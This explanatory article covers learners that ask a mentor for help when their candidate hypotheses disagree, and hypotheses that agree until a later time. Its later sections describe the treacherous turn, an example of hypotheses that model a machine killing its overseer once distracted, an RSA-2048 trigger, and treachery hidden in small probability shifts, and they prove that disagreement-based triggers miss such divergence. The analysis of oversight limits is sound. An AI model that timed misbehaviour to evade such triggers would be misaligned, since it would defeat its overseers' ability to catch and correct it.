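# Learners that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree, and hypotheses that agree until a later time

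## How a learner that asks for help decides when to ask

A learning system that makes decisions one after another can act on its own answer or hand the decision to a human or some other trusted supervisor. Handing over the decision is deference, and the supervisor who answers is the mentor. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a general practitioner who faces a similar choice with a puzzling patient. The doctor can either risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which will almost certainly take time and money. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose software must decide at each instant whether to keep steering or return control to the driver.

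Asking for help matters most when nobody can repair a mistake. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try all possible behaviors, including harmful ones, and their guarantees depend on the learner recovering. Plaut, Zhu and Russell dropped that assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs while asking a mentor only a limited number of questions. They proved that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost surely cause a catastrophe. But if the class of policies the mentor might follow is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of asking and the regret (the learner's shortfall against a benchmark) can fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking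 for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments where an action can permanently affect what the learner can do later.

A learner that asks for help needs a trigger, which is a rule for deciding at each step whether to act or defer to a mentor. Always deferring is safe but defeats the purpose of having a learner, while a learner that never defers makes no use of the mentor. A popular approach between these extremes is to keep several candidate answers, act while they agree, and ask when they differ.

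### Hypotheses and what the data leave of them

A hypothesis is a candidate rule that gives an answer, or a probability for each answer, for every possible input. The learner begins with a set of them, the hypothesis class $H$. At step $t$ it receives an input $x_t$. If it defers, the mentor supplies the correct answer $y_t$, the label. The hypotheses that fit every label so far make up the version space:

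$$V_t = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every labeled step } i < t\}.$$

A Bayesian learner keeps a more detailed record by giving each hypothesis a weight. The weight starts as a prior probability, and each time a label arrives, the learner multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gave that label. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose two hypotheses start at one half each, and the mentor gives a label to which one assigned probability 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their posterior weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If hypotheses give answers without probabilities, a single wrong answer reduces a hypothesis's weight to zero, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled.

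Nearly every guarantee in this area assumes realizability, which means that the correct hypothesis $h^*$ is in $H$. Without this assumption, the surviving hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer for an input, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct.

### Knows-what-it-knows learning

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned the idea into a formal model of learning called KWIK. They were generalizing from reinforcement learning, where several efficient algorithms already kept track of which parts of an environment they had measured accurately.

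1. The learner and the environment both know $H$ and two small numbers, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks the target $h^*$ from $H$, and may pick it as an adversary would.
2. At each step the environment picks an input $x_t$, again as an adversary might, and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner outputs either an answer $\hat{y}_t$ or the symbol $\perp$, which stands for "I don't know".
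4. An answer must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below $\delta$.
5. After a $\perp$ the learner observes the label, possibly with noise. After an answer it observes nothing.

The number of $\perp$ ("I don't know") outputs over the whole run must not exceed a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, ideally a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that define $H$. Without this bound, the model would be trivial, because a learner that always output $\perp$ would never be wrong.

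The adversary in step 2 makes this a demanding standard. Much of learning theory assumes that test inputs come from the same fixed distribution as the training inputs, which is a poor fit for a learner whose actions affect which inputs it sees next. KWIK makes no assumption about where inputs come from. It also differs from the older mistake-bound model, in which the learner must always answer but may make only a limited number of mistakes.

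Other models handle step 5 differently. In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, the learner sees the label only if it answers, so it loses information by abstaining. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), the learner sees the label after every step. In KWIK, a learner that acts gets no correction. This does no harm while its answers are right, but if realizability fails, the learner can keep answering wrongly without ever seeing the label that would expose the error.

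### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite class and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm that researchers in other branches of the field have also found independently. It stores the version space, which starts as all of $H$. For each input, it computes the answer of every surviving hypothesis. If the answers all agree, it outputs that answer. Otherwise, it outputs $\perp$, receives the label, and deletes every hypothesis whose answer differs from the label.

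The proof that this works has two halves. The algorithm deletes a hypothesis only for contradicting a correct label, which $h^*$ never does, so under realizability $h^*$ always survives. When the survivors are unanimous they therefore agree with $h^*$, and the answer is exactly right. As for the number of requests, each $\perp$ requires at least two survivors with different answers, and at most one of those answers can match the label. Every request thus removes at least one hypothesis. A version space that starts with $|H|$ members and must have at least two of them for a request to occur can produce at most $|H| - 1$ requests. (This second half does not need realizability. If $h^*$ is missing from the class the bound on requests still holds, and only the accuracy goes.)

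For example, an accounting program might have to approve payments up to some limit and refuse anything larger. Its four hypotheses are that the limit is \$100, \$200, \$300 or \$400. The correct limit is \$300.

| Payment | Answers of the surviving hypotheses | Program | Label | Limits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$80 | all approve | approves | none | 100, 200, 300, 400 |
| \$350 | 400 approves; 100, 200 and 300 refuse | asks | refuse | 100, 200, 300 |
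| \$150 | 200 and 300 approve; 100 refuses | asks | approve | 200, 300 |
| \$120 | both approve | approves | none | 200, 300 |
| \$250 | 300 approves; 200 refuses | asks | approve | 300 |
| \$450 | refuses | refuses | none | 300 |

The program asked three times, which is $|H| - 1$, and made no mistake. It also handled the \$120 payment correctly before it had identified the limit, because the remaining hypotheses agreed on that payment. A different order of inputs would have saved a question. If \$250 had come first, its label would have removed two hypotheses at once, and the label for \$350 would have decided between the other two. The learner can't count on a favorable order, however, and Sayedi and colleagues note that the bound is tight for classes of this type, intervals with an unknown endpoint.

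Whether $|H| - 1$ is a small number depends on the class. Li and colleagues imagine the owner of a bar with $n$ regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers, and a learner that memorized the outcome for each group might have to ask about all of them. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration asks at most 89 times. Other classes can require far more requests. Suppose that exactly one string of $n$ bits is positive and all the others are negative. A learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "negative" until it is wrong. Sayedi and colleagues show that a KWIK learner may have to ask $2^n - 1$ times, because any string it has not yet seen could be the positive one. They also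 show that, for a general finite class, allowing a single mistake cuts the worst case from $|H| - 1$ requests to about $\sqrt{2|H|}$, or from 999,999 to about 1,400 for a class of a million. This reduction is not worth the risk if the one mistake might be the catastrophe.

Enumerating hypotheses requires a finite list, but the principle of asking when they disagree does not. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent must find the lowest-cost path through a network, where the cost of each edge is the dot product of a known vector and an unknown weight vector $w$. On its first trip the agent learns that an edge $[1,1,1]$ costs 3 and an edge $[1,0,0]$ costs 1. Infinitely many weight vectors fit these data. They all give an edge $[0,1,1]$ a cost of $3 - 1 = 2$, so the agent knows that cost without crossing the edge. They disagree about the cost of $[0,0,1]$, so the agent can tell that it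 doesn't know that cost. An agent that settled on one plausible guess, $w = [1,1,1]$, would estimate that the path it had just taken costs 13 and the others cost 14, so it would keep taking that path forever, even though one of the others costs 12.

When labels are noisy, the learner has to ask more often, because a single label no longer refutes a hypothesis. Li and colleagues treat the case in which each hypothesis gives a probability that the label will be 1. If two hypotheses differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ on the present input, the learner outputs their average. If they differ by more, it asks for the label and adds to each hypothesis's running total the squared difference between its prediction and that label. In their analysis, after $\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{3}{\delta}$ requests, the hypothesis with the larger total is, with high probability, the wrong one. For $\varepsilon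 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner needs nearly 3,300 requests to choose between two hypotheses. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an explanatory article on KWIK, describes the same rule for a hundred experts. The learner answers if the predictions of all the experts who have done well so far lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and otherwise it asks the human.

### Query by committee

An older method compares a few hypotheses instead of all of them. In *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), the learner draws a committee of an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space, looks for an input that splits the committee evenly, and asks a teacher to label it. As the committee grows, each question comes closer to halving the version space, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can guarantee.

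*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyzes the smallest version, with a committee of two. Unlabeled inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. For each input, the algorithm draws two hypotheses from the version space according to their posterior weight. If they give the same answer, it discards the input. If they differ, it requests the label and removes the hypotheses that contradict it from the version space. It stops after enough consecutive inputs without a disagreement. By the paper's formula, a learner that has used ten labels needs about 180 of these to reach an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent reliability.

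The method was designed to save labels, not to prevent harm. Freund and colleagues consider tasks like speech recognition, where recordings cost almost nothing but transcribing them takes expensive human work. They prove that for some classes of problem the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of labels. During training, the algorithm discards inputs on which the committee agrees. To use disagreement as a trigger for deference, the learner would have to act on the shared answer instead, and the committee's small size would become a weakness because it can miss dissent. If hypotheses with a combined posterior weight $p$ give one answer and all the rest give the other, two random draws differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. A dissenting view with a weight of 1 percent therefore leads to a request about 2 percent of the time, whereas the enumeration algorithm would ask every time.

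### Ensemble disagreement

A neural network has too many possible settings to list all those that fit the data. Researchers usually train an ensemble instead, which is several networks trained separately on the same task, and use the spread of their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They hope the networks will give similar outputs near the training data, which constrain them all, and different outputs elsewhere.

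Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, built a trigger of this kind for imitation learning, in which a system (the novice) learns a task by copying an expert, who plays the part of the mentor. Each of $K$ networks proposes an action $a_k$, and the novice's action is their mean $\bar{a}$. The variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - \bar{a})^2$$

measures the novice's doubt. If it exceeds a threshold $\chi$, the expert acts. Menda and colleagues call this the doubt rule. Their full method adds a discrepancy rule, under which the expert also takes over if the novice's action lies too far from the expert's own. That check presupposes that the expert has already been consulted, so only the doubt rule can serve as a reason to ask. Nor is the arrangement quite that of KWIK, since the training procedure records the expert's action at every step, including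 those at which the novice acts.

Menda and colleagues tested the two rules separately. In the first task, balancing an inverted pendulum with an ensemble of ten networks, they tuned both thresholds so that each rule let the novice act in an equally large part of the space of positions and speeds. The doubt rule let the novice act close to the states in its training data, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered regions, including dangerous ones where novice and expert agreed by chance. On a simulated running robot, with five networks, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same reduction in the joint score of novice and expert. This is decent evidence that the variance tracks how familiar a state is. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume familiar states are safe, and they list relaxing this assumption as future work. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses the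 rule as its baseline, with the standard deviation in place of the variance.

### The common rule

The three methods differ in which hypotheses they compare and in how they measure disagreement. Write $C_t$ for the hypotheses under comparison at step $t$, $D$ for a measure of the spread among their answers, and $\theta$ for a threshold. Then the trigger is

$$\text{ask at step } t \iff D\big(\{h(x_t) : h \in C_t\}\big) > \theta.$$

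In the enumeration algorithm, $C_t$ is the whole version space, $D$ is the largest gap between any two answers, and $\theta$ is zero, or $\varepsilon$ if the labels are noisy. Query by committee uses the same $D$ and $\theta$, but $C_t$ is a few random draws. For an ensemble, $C_t$ is the set of trained networks, $D$ is the variance, and $\theta$ is $\chi$. The only input in the formula is the present one, $x_t$.

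The choice of $D$ affects when the learner asks. The largest gap is sensitive to a single network that disagrees with the rest, while the variance also depends on how many disagree. If nine networks out of ten output 0 and the tenth outputs 1, the variance is 0.09. If they split evenly, it is 0.25. With a variance threshold of 0.1, the learner would ask when the networks split evenly but not when only one disagrees, even though that one may be right.

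### What the rule catches

A well-known story about tanks illustrates the kind of problem this rule handles best. As *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells it, the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. The researchers then found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which investigates the story's origins, concludes that it probably never happened, but the fault it describes is real. Two hypotheses fit the training pictures equally well, one about the type of tank and one about brightness. An ordinary classifier picks one of them, most likely the simpler, without indicating that the other also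 fit.

Taylor and colleagues ask what a KWIK learner would do with the same pictures. Suppose its class contains one hypothesis that classifies by tank type and another that classifies by brightness. Both remain after training because they give the same label to every training picture. The learner doesn't ask about another bright picture of a Soviet tank, because "Soviet" is correct whichever hypothesis is true. But for a bright picture of an American tank, the first hypothesis gives "American" and the second gives "Soviet", so the learner outputs $\perp$ and a human supplies the label. That label eliminates the brightness hypothesis, and the learner classifies by type from then on. This takes one request and happens before the learner gives any wrong answer, and nobody has to suspect in advance that brightness will be a problem.

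The learner needs to have the right hypothesis on its list. If every hypothesis on the list relied on brightness in some way, they would all label the bright American tank "Soviet", and the learner would not ask for help. Taylor and colleagues point out that this assumption, called realizability, is a strong one for a real-world system, and that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables.

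## What it means for two hypotheses to agree until a later time

The learner in the tank example asks for help when it meets a new kind of picture, a bright photograph of an American tank. But two hypotheses can also give different answers about a case that looks just like hundreds of earlier ones, because the date has changed or something has happened in the meantime.

Let $h$ and $g$ be two hypotheses, and let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the inputs in the order the learner receives them. The hypotheses diverge at step $T$ if

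$$h(x_t) = g(x_t) \text{ for every } t < T, \quad \text{and} \quad h(x_T) \neq g(x_T).$$

$T$ is the divergence step. If $g$ is the correct hypothesis $h^*$, then $h$ is a late-diverging hypothesis, which means that $h$ answers correctly on every input before step $T$ and incorrectly at step $T$. After step $T$, the definition allows $h$ to give either correct or incorrect answers.

The divergence step depends on the inputs as well as on the two hypotheses. In the accounting example, the hypotheses with limits of \$200 and \$300 diverge at the first payment between those amounts, which might arrive on the first day or never.

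### Why the input must contain a clock

Two hypotheses $h$ and $g$ that agree before time $T$ can disagree at $T$ only if the learner has never seen the input $x_T$ before. A hypothesis is a function of the input, so it always gives the same output for the same input. If $x_T$ exactly repeats an earlier input $x_s$, then $h(x_T) = h(x_s) = g(x_s) = g(x_T)$.

Suppose the accounting program sees only the amount of each payment, and the company makes payments of 40 different amounts. Once each amount has come up, any two hypotheses that still agree will always agree. This is no longer true if the input also includes the date. A \$120 payment on March 3 is then a different input from a \$120 payment on March 4, so a hypothesis can approve one and refuse the other. Including a step counter or a record of past events has the same effect.

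In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe a learner that imitates a human. Each hypothesis about the human takes the complete history of actions and observations as its input. This history grows at every step, so no input recurs, and a hypothesis can change its behavior at any time. Cohen and colleagues wanted this generality because earlier formal work on imitation learning had assumed environments that restart.

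Leaving the date out of the input does not easily solve the problem, because the correct answer may depend on the date and other parts of the input may reveal it. Evan Hubinger made the second point in the discussion of Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post that presents the same research. A system that reads text from the internet can infer the year.

### Green and grue

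The best-known pair of hypotheses that agree until a later time comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future date, such as January 1, 2030, a thing is grue if it is examined before that date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about the first new emerald examined in 2030.

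Goodman's definition doesn't require the stones to change color, though readers often think it does. If all emeralds were grue, the green ones would be those that people happened to examine first.

The learner's input is an emerald and the date it is examined, and the answer is the emerald's color. Suppose the learner starts with a weight of 0.99 on "green" and 0.01 on "grue". For an emerald examined in 2026, both hypotheses give the label "green" a probability of 1, so the learner multiplies both weights by 1. The weights would be unchanged even after a million such emeralds. Until 2030, only the prior separates the two hypotheses, and a trigger that compares their answers detects no disagreement. From 2030 on, a single green emerald reduces the weight of "grue" to zero.

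The date in its definition is a poor reason to dismiss "grue", because "green" can also be defined with a date. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The definition of late divergence is also neutral between the two hypotheses, since $h$ and $g$ can be swapped in the formula. One of them is the late-diverging hypothesis only because the other is correct. If emeralds really were grue, "green" would be the one that started giving wrong predictions in 2030.

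"Grue" also has a different version for every possible date. Suppose a learner starts with 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, of which "green" is correct and the other 999 switch to blue on 999 successive days. The learner sees one emerald a day. Each day exactly one of the remaining hypotheses predicts blue, so the learner asks for a label, which removes only that hypothesis. After 500 days, the weight of the correct hypothesis has risen only from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. Cohen and colleagues describe this pattern as an extreme case for their own learner, and contrast it with one in which half of the hypotheses predict one action and half another. In that second case, a single label nearly doubles the weight of the correct hypothesis, and about ten such labels would single it out from 1,000.

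### Dates, events and running totals

Late divergence is common in everyday life and usually involves no motive. Suppose a shop gives its members 10 percent off through June 30, and a pricing program learns from the cashiers' decisions in the spring. "Members get 10 percent off" and "members get 10 percent off through June 30" fit every spring sale equally well. The second is correct, and the first wrongly keeps giving the discount from July 1 on. The late-diverging hypothesis here is the one that never changes, so someone who checked only rules with a built-in date would miss it.

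In other cases, the divergence step depends on when some event happens. A clinic might send all its heart patients to the same specialist until she retires. Someone who read both hypotheses, one with an exception for her retirement and one without, would know what event to watch for but not when it would happen. Some events are also hard to simulate in testing. Hubinger's example was a system that behaves well until it learns that someone has factored RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Testers could not convincingly fake this event without factoring the number themselves.

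A condition can also build up gradually. Under some health insurance plans, patients pay their own bills until the year's total reaches a set amount, such as \$1,000, and the insurer pays after that. If every bill is for \$200, the patient pays the first five and the insurer pays the sixth, though nothing about the sixth bill itself is unusual. A learner that saw only the current bill could not express the correct rule, because the rule depends on the running total.

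Hubinger gave a less ordinary example of a gradual condition in the discussion of Cohen's post. A group of wrong hypotheses might match the correct one until their combined posterior weight was so large that the learner no longer consulted the correct one, and then all stop matching it at once. The posterior weights depend on the history, so a hypothesis that takes the history as input can contain such a condition.

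### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn," in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, strikes without warning to pursue its own goals. In terms of the definition, this is a late divergence with a motive, because the system behaves as its makers want until the step at which misbehaving serves its goals better.

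A system can make such a turn without having pretended beforehand. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful, and the AI becomes more helpful as its abilities grow. Then it discovers that it could achieve the same goal better by putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

Koen Holtman gave an example for the imitation learner in the discussion of Cohen's post. Each wrong hypothesis models the human as choosing whatever action will bring the most future reward, and each uses a different reward function. All of them share an accurate model of the world. The human works alone with the machine and keeps a hammer nearby to smash it if it misbehaves. For every reward function, the best policy is to do exactly what the human expects until the human is distracted enough for the machine to kill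 them. At that step, all the wrong hypotheses predict killing the human. They begin to differ only at the next step, when each reward function favors a different action. A learner that compared only these hypotheses would therefore find no disagreement about killing the human.

The trigger compares only the hypotheses' answers, so the motive behind an answer doesn't affect whether the trigger reacts. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, uses "treacherous turn" for any case in which a learned system seems to perform well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals once it is in use, whether or not it intends to deceive.

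A motive affects when the hypotheses are likely to diverge. Goodman's date is arbitrary, and little is at stake on most dates. A system with a goal has reason to wait until a wrong action would most advance that goal. Demski points out that a guarantee of very few errors would still allow one at a critical time.

### Neighboring problems

Some hypotheses differ in meaning but never diverge. Cohen's post compares a model of the whole world with a model of the world outside the learner's computer. As long as the computer's walls don't break, both models fit everything the learner observes equally well, so no label can favor either one, and choosing the "wrong" one does no harm.

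A shared error is more serious than late divergence. It would occur in the tank example if every hypothesis relied on brightness and the correct one was missing. Late divergence can occur even when the correct hypothesis has been present from the start, in which case the disagreement appears at step $T$. Both problems would occur together if Holtman's learner had lost the correct hypothesis before the human was distracted.

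Random noise can look like late divergence. If a mentor approves a certain kind of payment 99 percent of the time, a refusal after 80 approvals in a row doesn't mean the rule has changed. A hypothesis that gives approval a probability of 0.99 is correct both before and after the refusal. When hypotheses give probabilities, whether they agree depends on those probabilities, not on which label comes up.

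Noise also makes hypotheses harder to tell apart. In a toy example from Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent recommends restaurants to demanding clients. For each client, the agent asks for features such as a Michelin star with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A single "no" rules out a probability of 1. But each "yes" only doubles the odds of 2/3 over 1/3, and each "no" halves them. Starting from even odds, it takes about 20 labels on average to favor the correct value by 100 to 1.

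### Probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501

The definition is harder to apply when two probabilities are almost equal. Suppose a human chooses between two actions, A and B, at every step. One hypothesis always gives A a probability of 0.500, and the other always gives it 0.501. Strictly speaking, they diverge at step 1, but the difference is very hard to detect. If 0.500 is correct, the average evidence from one label is

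$$0.5\ln\frac{0.500}{0.501} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.500}{0.499} \approx 0.000002.$$

Nats measure evidence as the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, so reaching them would take about 2.3 million labels. Because individual labels are random, the odds after that many labels would still favor the wrong hypothesis about 6 percent of the time.

If a learner asks for a label only when two hypotheses' probabilities differ by more than 0.01, it will never ask when they differ by 0.001. In KWIK learning, a learner that doesn't ask sees no label, so the odds between the hypotheses would be the same after a billion steps as at the start. With a threshold of zero, the learner would instead ask at every step for millions of steps.

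One solution is to define $T$ as the first step at which the answers differ by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.01, this pair never diverges. If the second hypothesis changed its probability to 0.9 at step 1,001, $T$ would be 1,001.

Demski asks what should count as agreement and mentions two options. Hypotheses might have to name the same most probable answer, or their probabilities might have to fall within a small range. These two tests can give opposite results. Probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 are very close but favor different answers, while 0.501 and 0.999 favor the same answer but are far apart.

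The learner designed by Cohen and colleagues asks for help with a probability that depends on how much its most probable hypotheses, the top set, disagree, rather than whenever disagreement passes a fixed threshold. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives that action, and it asks the human with the remaining probability. In this example the lowest probabilities are 0.500 for A and 0.499 for B, which leaves 0.001, so the learner would ask about once every 1,000 steps. Since it learns about the human only when it asks, it would need about 2.3 billion steps to collect 2.3 million labels.

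An error of 0.001 in the probability of A hardly matters in a single decision, but over a million decisions it adds about 1,000 extra choices of A, which could matter a great deal if A is harmful. Paul Christiano noted in the discussion of Cohen's post that when the human's behavior is partly random, treacherous behavior can consist of small shifts in probability. A hypothesis like this would be slightly wrong from the first step, and its error might never become large enough to trigger a request for help.

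## Why the trigger stays silent until the hypotheses diverge

Suppose the shop's pricing program uses the enumeration algorithm. On the evening of June 30, it still holds both the hypothesis that the members' discount is permanent and the hypothesis that the discount ends that night. The two hypotheses have not caused it to ask a cashier anything all spring, and they will first do so when a member buys something on July 1. The program is working correctly, because its trigger compares the hypotheses' answers about the current sale, and those answers are the same until July.

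The general argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. At each step $t$, the trigger's decision depends on the hypotheses under comparison only through their answers to the current input $x_t$.
2. A late-diverging hypothesis $h$ and the correct hypothesis $h^*$ give the same answer to $x_t$ at every step before the divergence step $T$.
3. Therefore the difference between $h$ and $h^*$ causes no request before $T$.

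The first premise restates the common formula for the trigger, and the second is the definition of late divergence. The conclusion means that, before $T$, the learner would ask just as often if $h$ were a second copy of $h^*$. The learner may still ask before $T$, since other hypotheses may disagree.

### The proof for each trigger

For the version space, compare two learners that run the enumeration algorithm on the same task with the same class, except that the second has a copy of $h^*$ in place of $h$. At step 1 their version spaces match except for this substitution. Suppose this still holds at some step $t < T$. Since $h(x_t) = h^*(x_t)$, both learners compute the same set of answers, so they either both act, with the same answer, or both ask. If they ask, the label agrees with $h^*$ and therefore with $h$, so $h$ and the copy both survive, and the label removes the same other hypotheses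 from each version space. The next input may depend on what the learner did, but both did the same thing. The version spaces therefore match at step $t+1$ except for the substitution, and by induction the two learners ask at the same steps before $T$.

This holds for any two hypotheses that agree until $T$, even if both are wrong, because a label that removes one of them before $T$ also removes the other. The argument therefore doesn't need realizability.

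For a committee of two, the chance of a request is $2F(1-F)$, where $F$ is the combined weight of the hypotheses that give one of the two answers. Before $T$, $h$ and $h^*$ always give the same answer, so moving all of $h$'s weight to $h^*$ would change neither $F$ nor the chance of a request.

The weight of $h$ can still affect how likely the committee is to detect other errors. Suppose $h^*$ has a weight of 0.1, $h$ has 0.8, and a third hypothesis, which is wrong about the current input, has 0.1. Then $F = 0.9$, and the committee asks with a probability of 18 percent. Without $h$, the other two would each have a weight of one half, and the probability would be 50 percent. The late-diverging hypothesis lowers the probability here because it adds its weight to the correct answer.

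In an ensemble, replacing a late-diverging network with a copy of a correct one changes none of the outputs before $T$, so the mean and variance stay the same. If every network matches the correct one, each output equals the mean and the variance is zero. Real networks seldom agree exactly, but if all their outputs lie within $\eta$ of each other, the variance is at most $\eta^2/4$, which it reaches when half the outputs sit at each end of the range. With a variance threshold of 0.01, the outputs can differ by as much as 0.2 without causing a request. The discrepancy rule of Menda and colleagues, which compares the novice's action with the expert's, would not trigger either, because the networks' action matches the expert's before $T$.

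### Why labels do not separate the pair

Asking more often would not help, because the labels before $T$ fit both hypotheses equally well. Let $w_t(h)$ be the posterior weight of $h$ at step $t$. When the learner sees the label $y_t$, the odds between the two hypotheses change as follows:

$$\frac{w_{t+1}(h)}{w_{t+1}(h^*)} = \frac{w_t(h)}{w_t(h^*)} \times \frac{P(y_t \mid x_t, h)}{P(y_t \mid x_t, h^*)}.$$

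The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Before $T$, it equals 1 because both hypotheses give every possible label the same probability, so the odds at step $T$ are still the prior odds. In the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues, only the actions that the human chose count as evidence, so the odds also stay the same when the learner acts alone.

Although the odds between $h^*$ and $h$ are fixed, their weights can rise. Suppose $h^*$ and $h$ have a weight of 0.3 each and a third hypothesis has 0.4. The learner asks for help, and the label refutes the third hypothesis. The weights of $h^*$ and $h$ both rise to 0.5, so the request has eliminated one wrong hypothesis but increased the weight of another, $h$.

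Information theory gives the same result in another form. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, measure how much a label is expected to reveal about which hypothesis is correct. In the notation used here, their formula is

$$I_t = \mathrm{Ent}\Big(\sum_h w_t(h)\,P(y \mid x_t, h)\Big) - \sum_h w_t(h)\,\mathrm{Ent}\big(P(y \mid x_t, h)\big).$$

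Ent stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was correct.

Suppose $h$ and $h^*$ are the only hypotheses left, with equal weights, and both give approval a probability of 0.7. The learner is quite unsure what the mentor will decide, and the first term is 0.88 bits. But knowing the correct hypothesis would not reduce that uncertainty, so the second term is also 0.88 bits, and the label carries no information about which hypothesis is correct. If at step $T$ one hypothesis gives approval a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. The label then provides one bit of information about which hypothesis is correct,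 the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide.

Some older methods leave out the second term. Houlsby and colleagues explain that a learner using only its uncertainty about the label can't distinguish uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct from noise in the labels, and it may keep asking about the noisiest inputs. Such a learner would ask the mentor about every 70-30 decision before $T$ without getting any closer to separating $h$ from $h^*$.

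For query by committee with noise-free labels, the expected information from a label is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $F$. This entropy is zero exactly when the chance of a request, $2F(1-F)$, is zero. The committee therefore loses no information by not asking when all the hypotheses agree, so the rule is a sound way to save labels. However, no label before $T$ could help tell the hypotheses apart.

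### What a long silence is worth as evidence

In one setting, if a learner acts for months without asking, it is sound to conclude that its remaining hypotheses are harmless. The stopping rule of Freund and colleagues ends training after a long enough run of inputs without a disagreement, such as 180 inputs in the example of a learner that has used ten labels. If the committee disagreed on more than 5 percent of inputs, the chance of 180 agreements in a row would be less than $0.95^{180}$, or about 1 in 10,000.

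The calculation assumes that inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution, which makes past inputs a fair sample of future ones. This assumption fails when the input includes the date or time. No spring sale has a July date, so 180 or even 18,000 spring sales without a disagreement give no evidence about whether the pricing hypotheses will agree in July.

Silence rules out divergence at the steps already passed, provided the trigger would have caught it. Suppose an operator gives even odds that the learner holds a single late-diverging hypothesis, and thinks that if it does, $T$ is equally likely to be any step from 1 to 1,000. After 500 steps without a request, the probability of such a hypothesis has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. But the probability of divergence at the next step has risen from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,500, because fewer possible steps remain.

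Even this modest reassurance depends on the assumption about $T$. If the hypotheses diverge only when a certain event occurs, such as the specialist's retirement, every step before the event looks the same whether or not a late-diverging hypothesis is present, so the operator's evidence also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Lower thresholds and extra questions

Lowering the trigger's threshold does not help while the hypotheses give identical answers. Their spread is then zero, which does not exceed any threshold of zero or more, and a negative threshold would cause a request at every step. A lower threshold does help when hypotheses drift apart gradually. If two probabilities differ by 0.02 in May, 0.05 in June and 0.9 in July, a threshold of 0.01 triggers a request in May, while a threshold of 0.1 triggers one only in July.

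Another remedy is to ask the mentor about some current inputs at random, whether or not the hypotheses agree. Before $T$, each of these extra labels has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any number of them leaves the odds unchanged. The learner could ask at every single step and would still reach step $T$ with both hypotheses. This also shows that the rule in KWIK learning against giving labels to a learner that acts is not the source of the problem. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues the learner sees every label, and in EnsembleDAgger the training procedure records the expert's action at every step, but in both cases a late-diverging hypothesis fits all of the data until $T$. (Random questions can catch other errors, including those that arise because the correct hypothesis is missing.)

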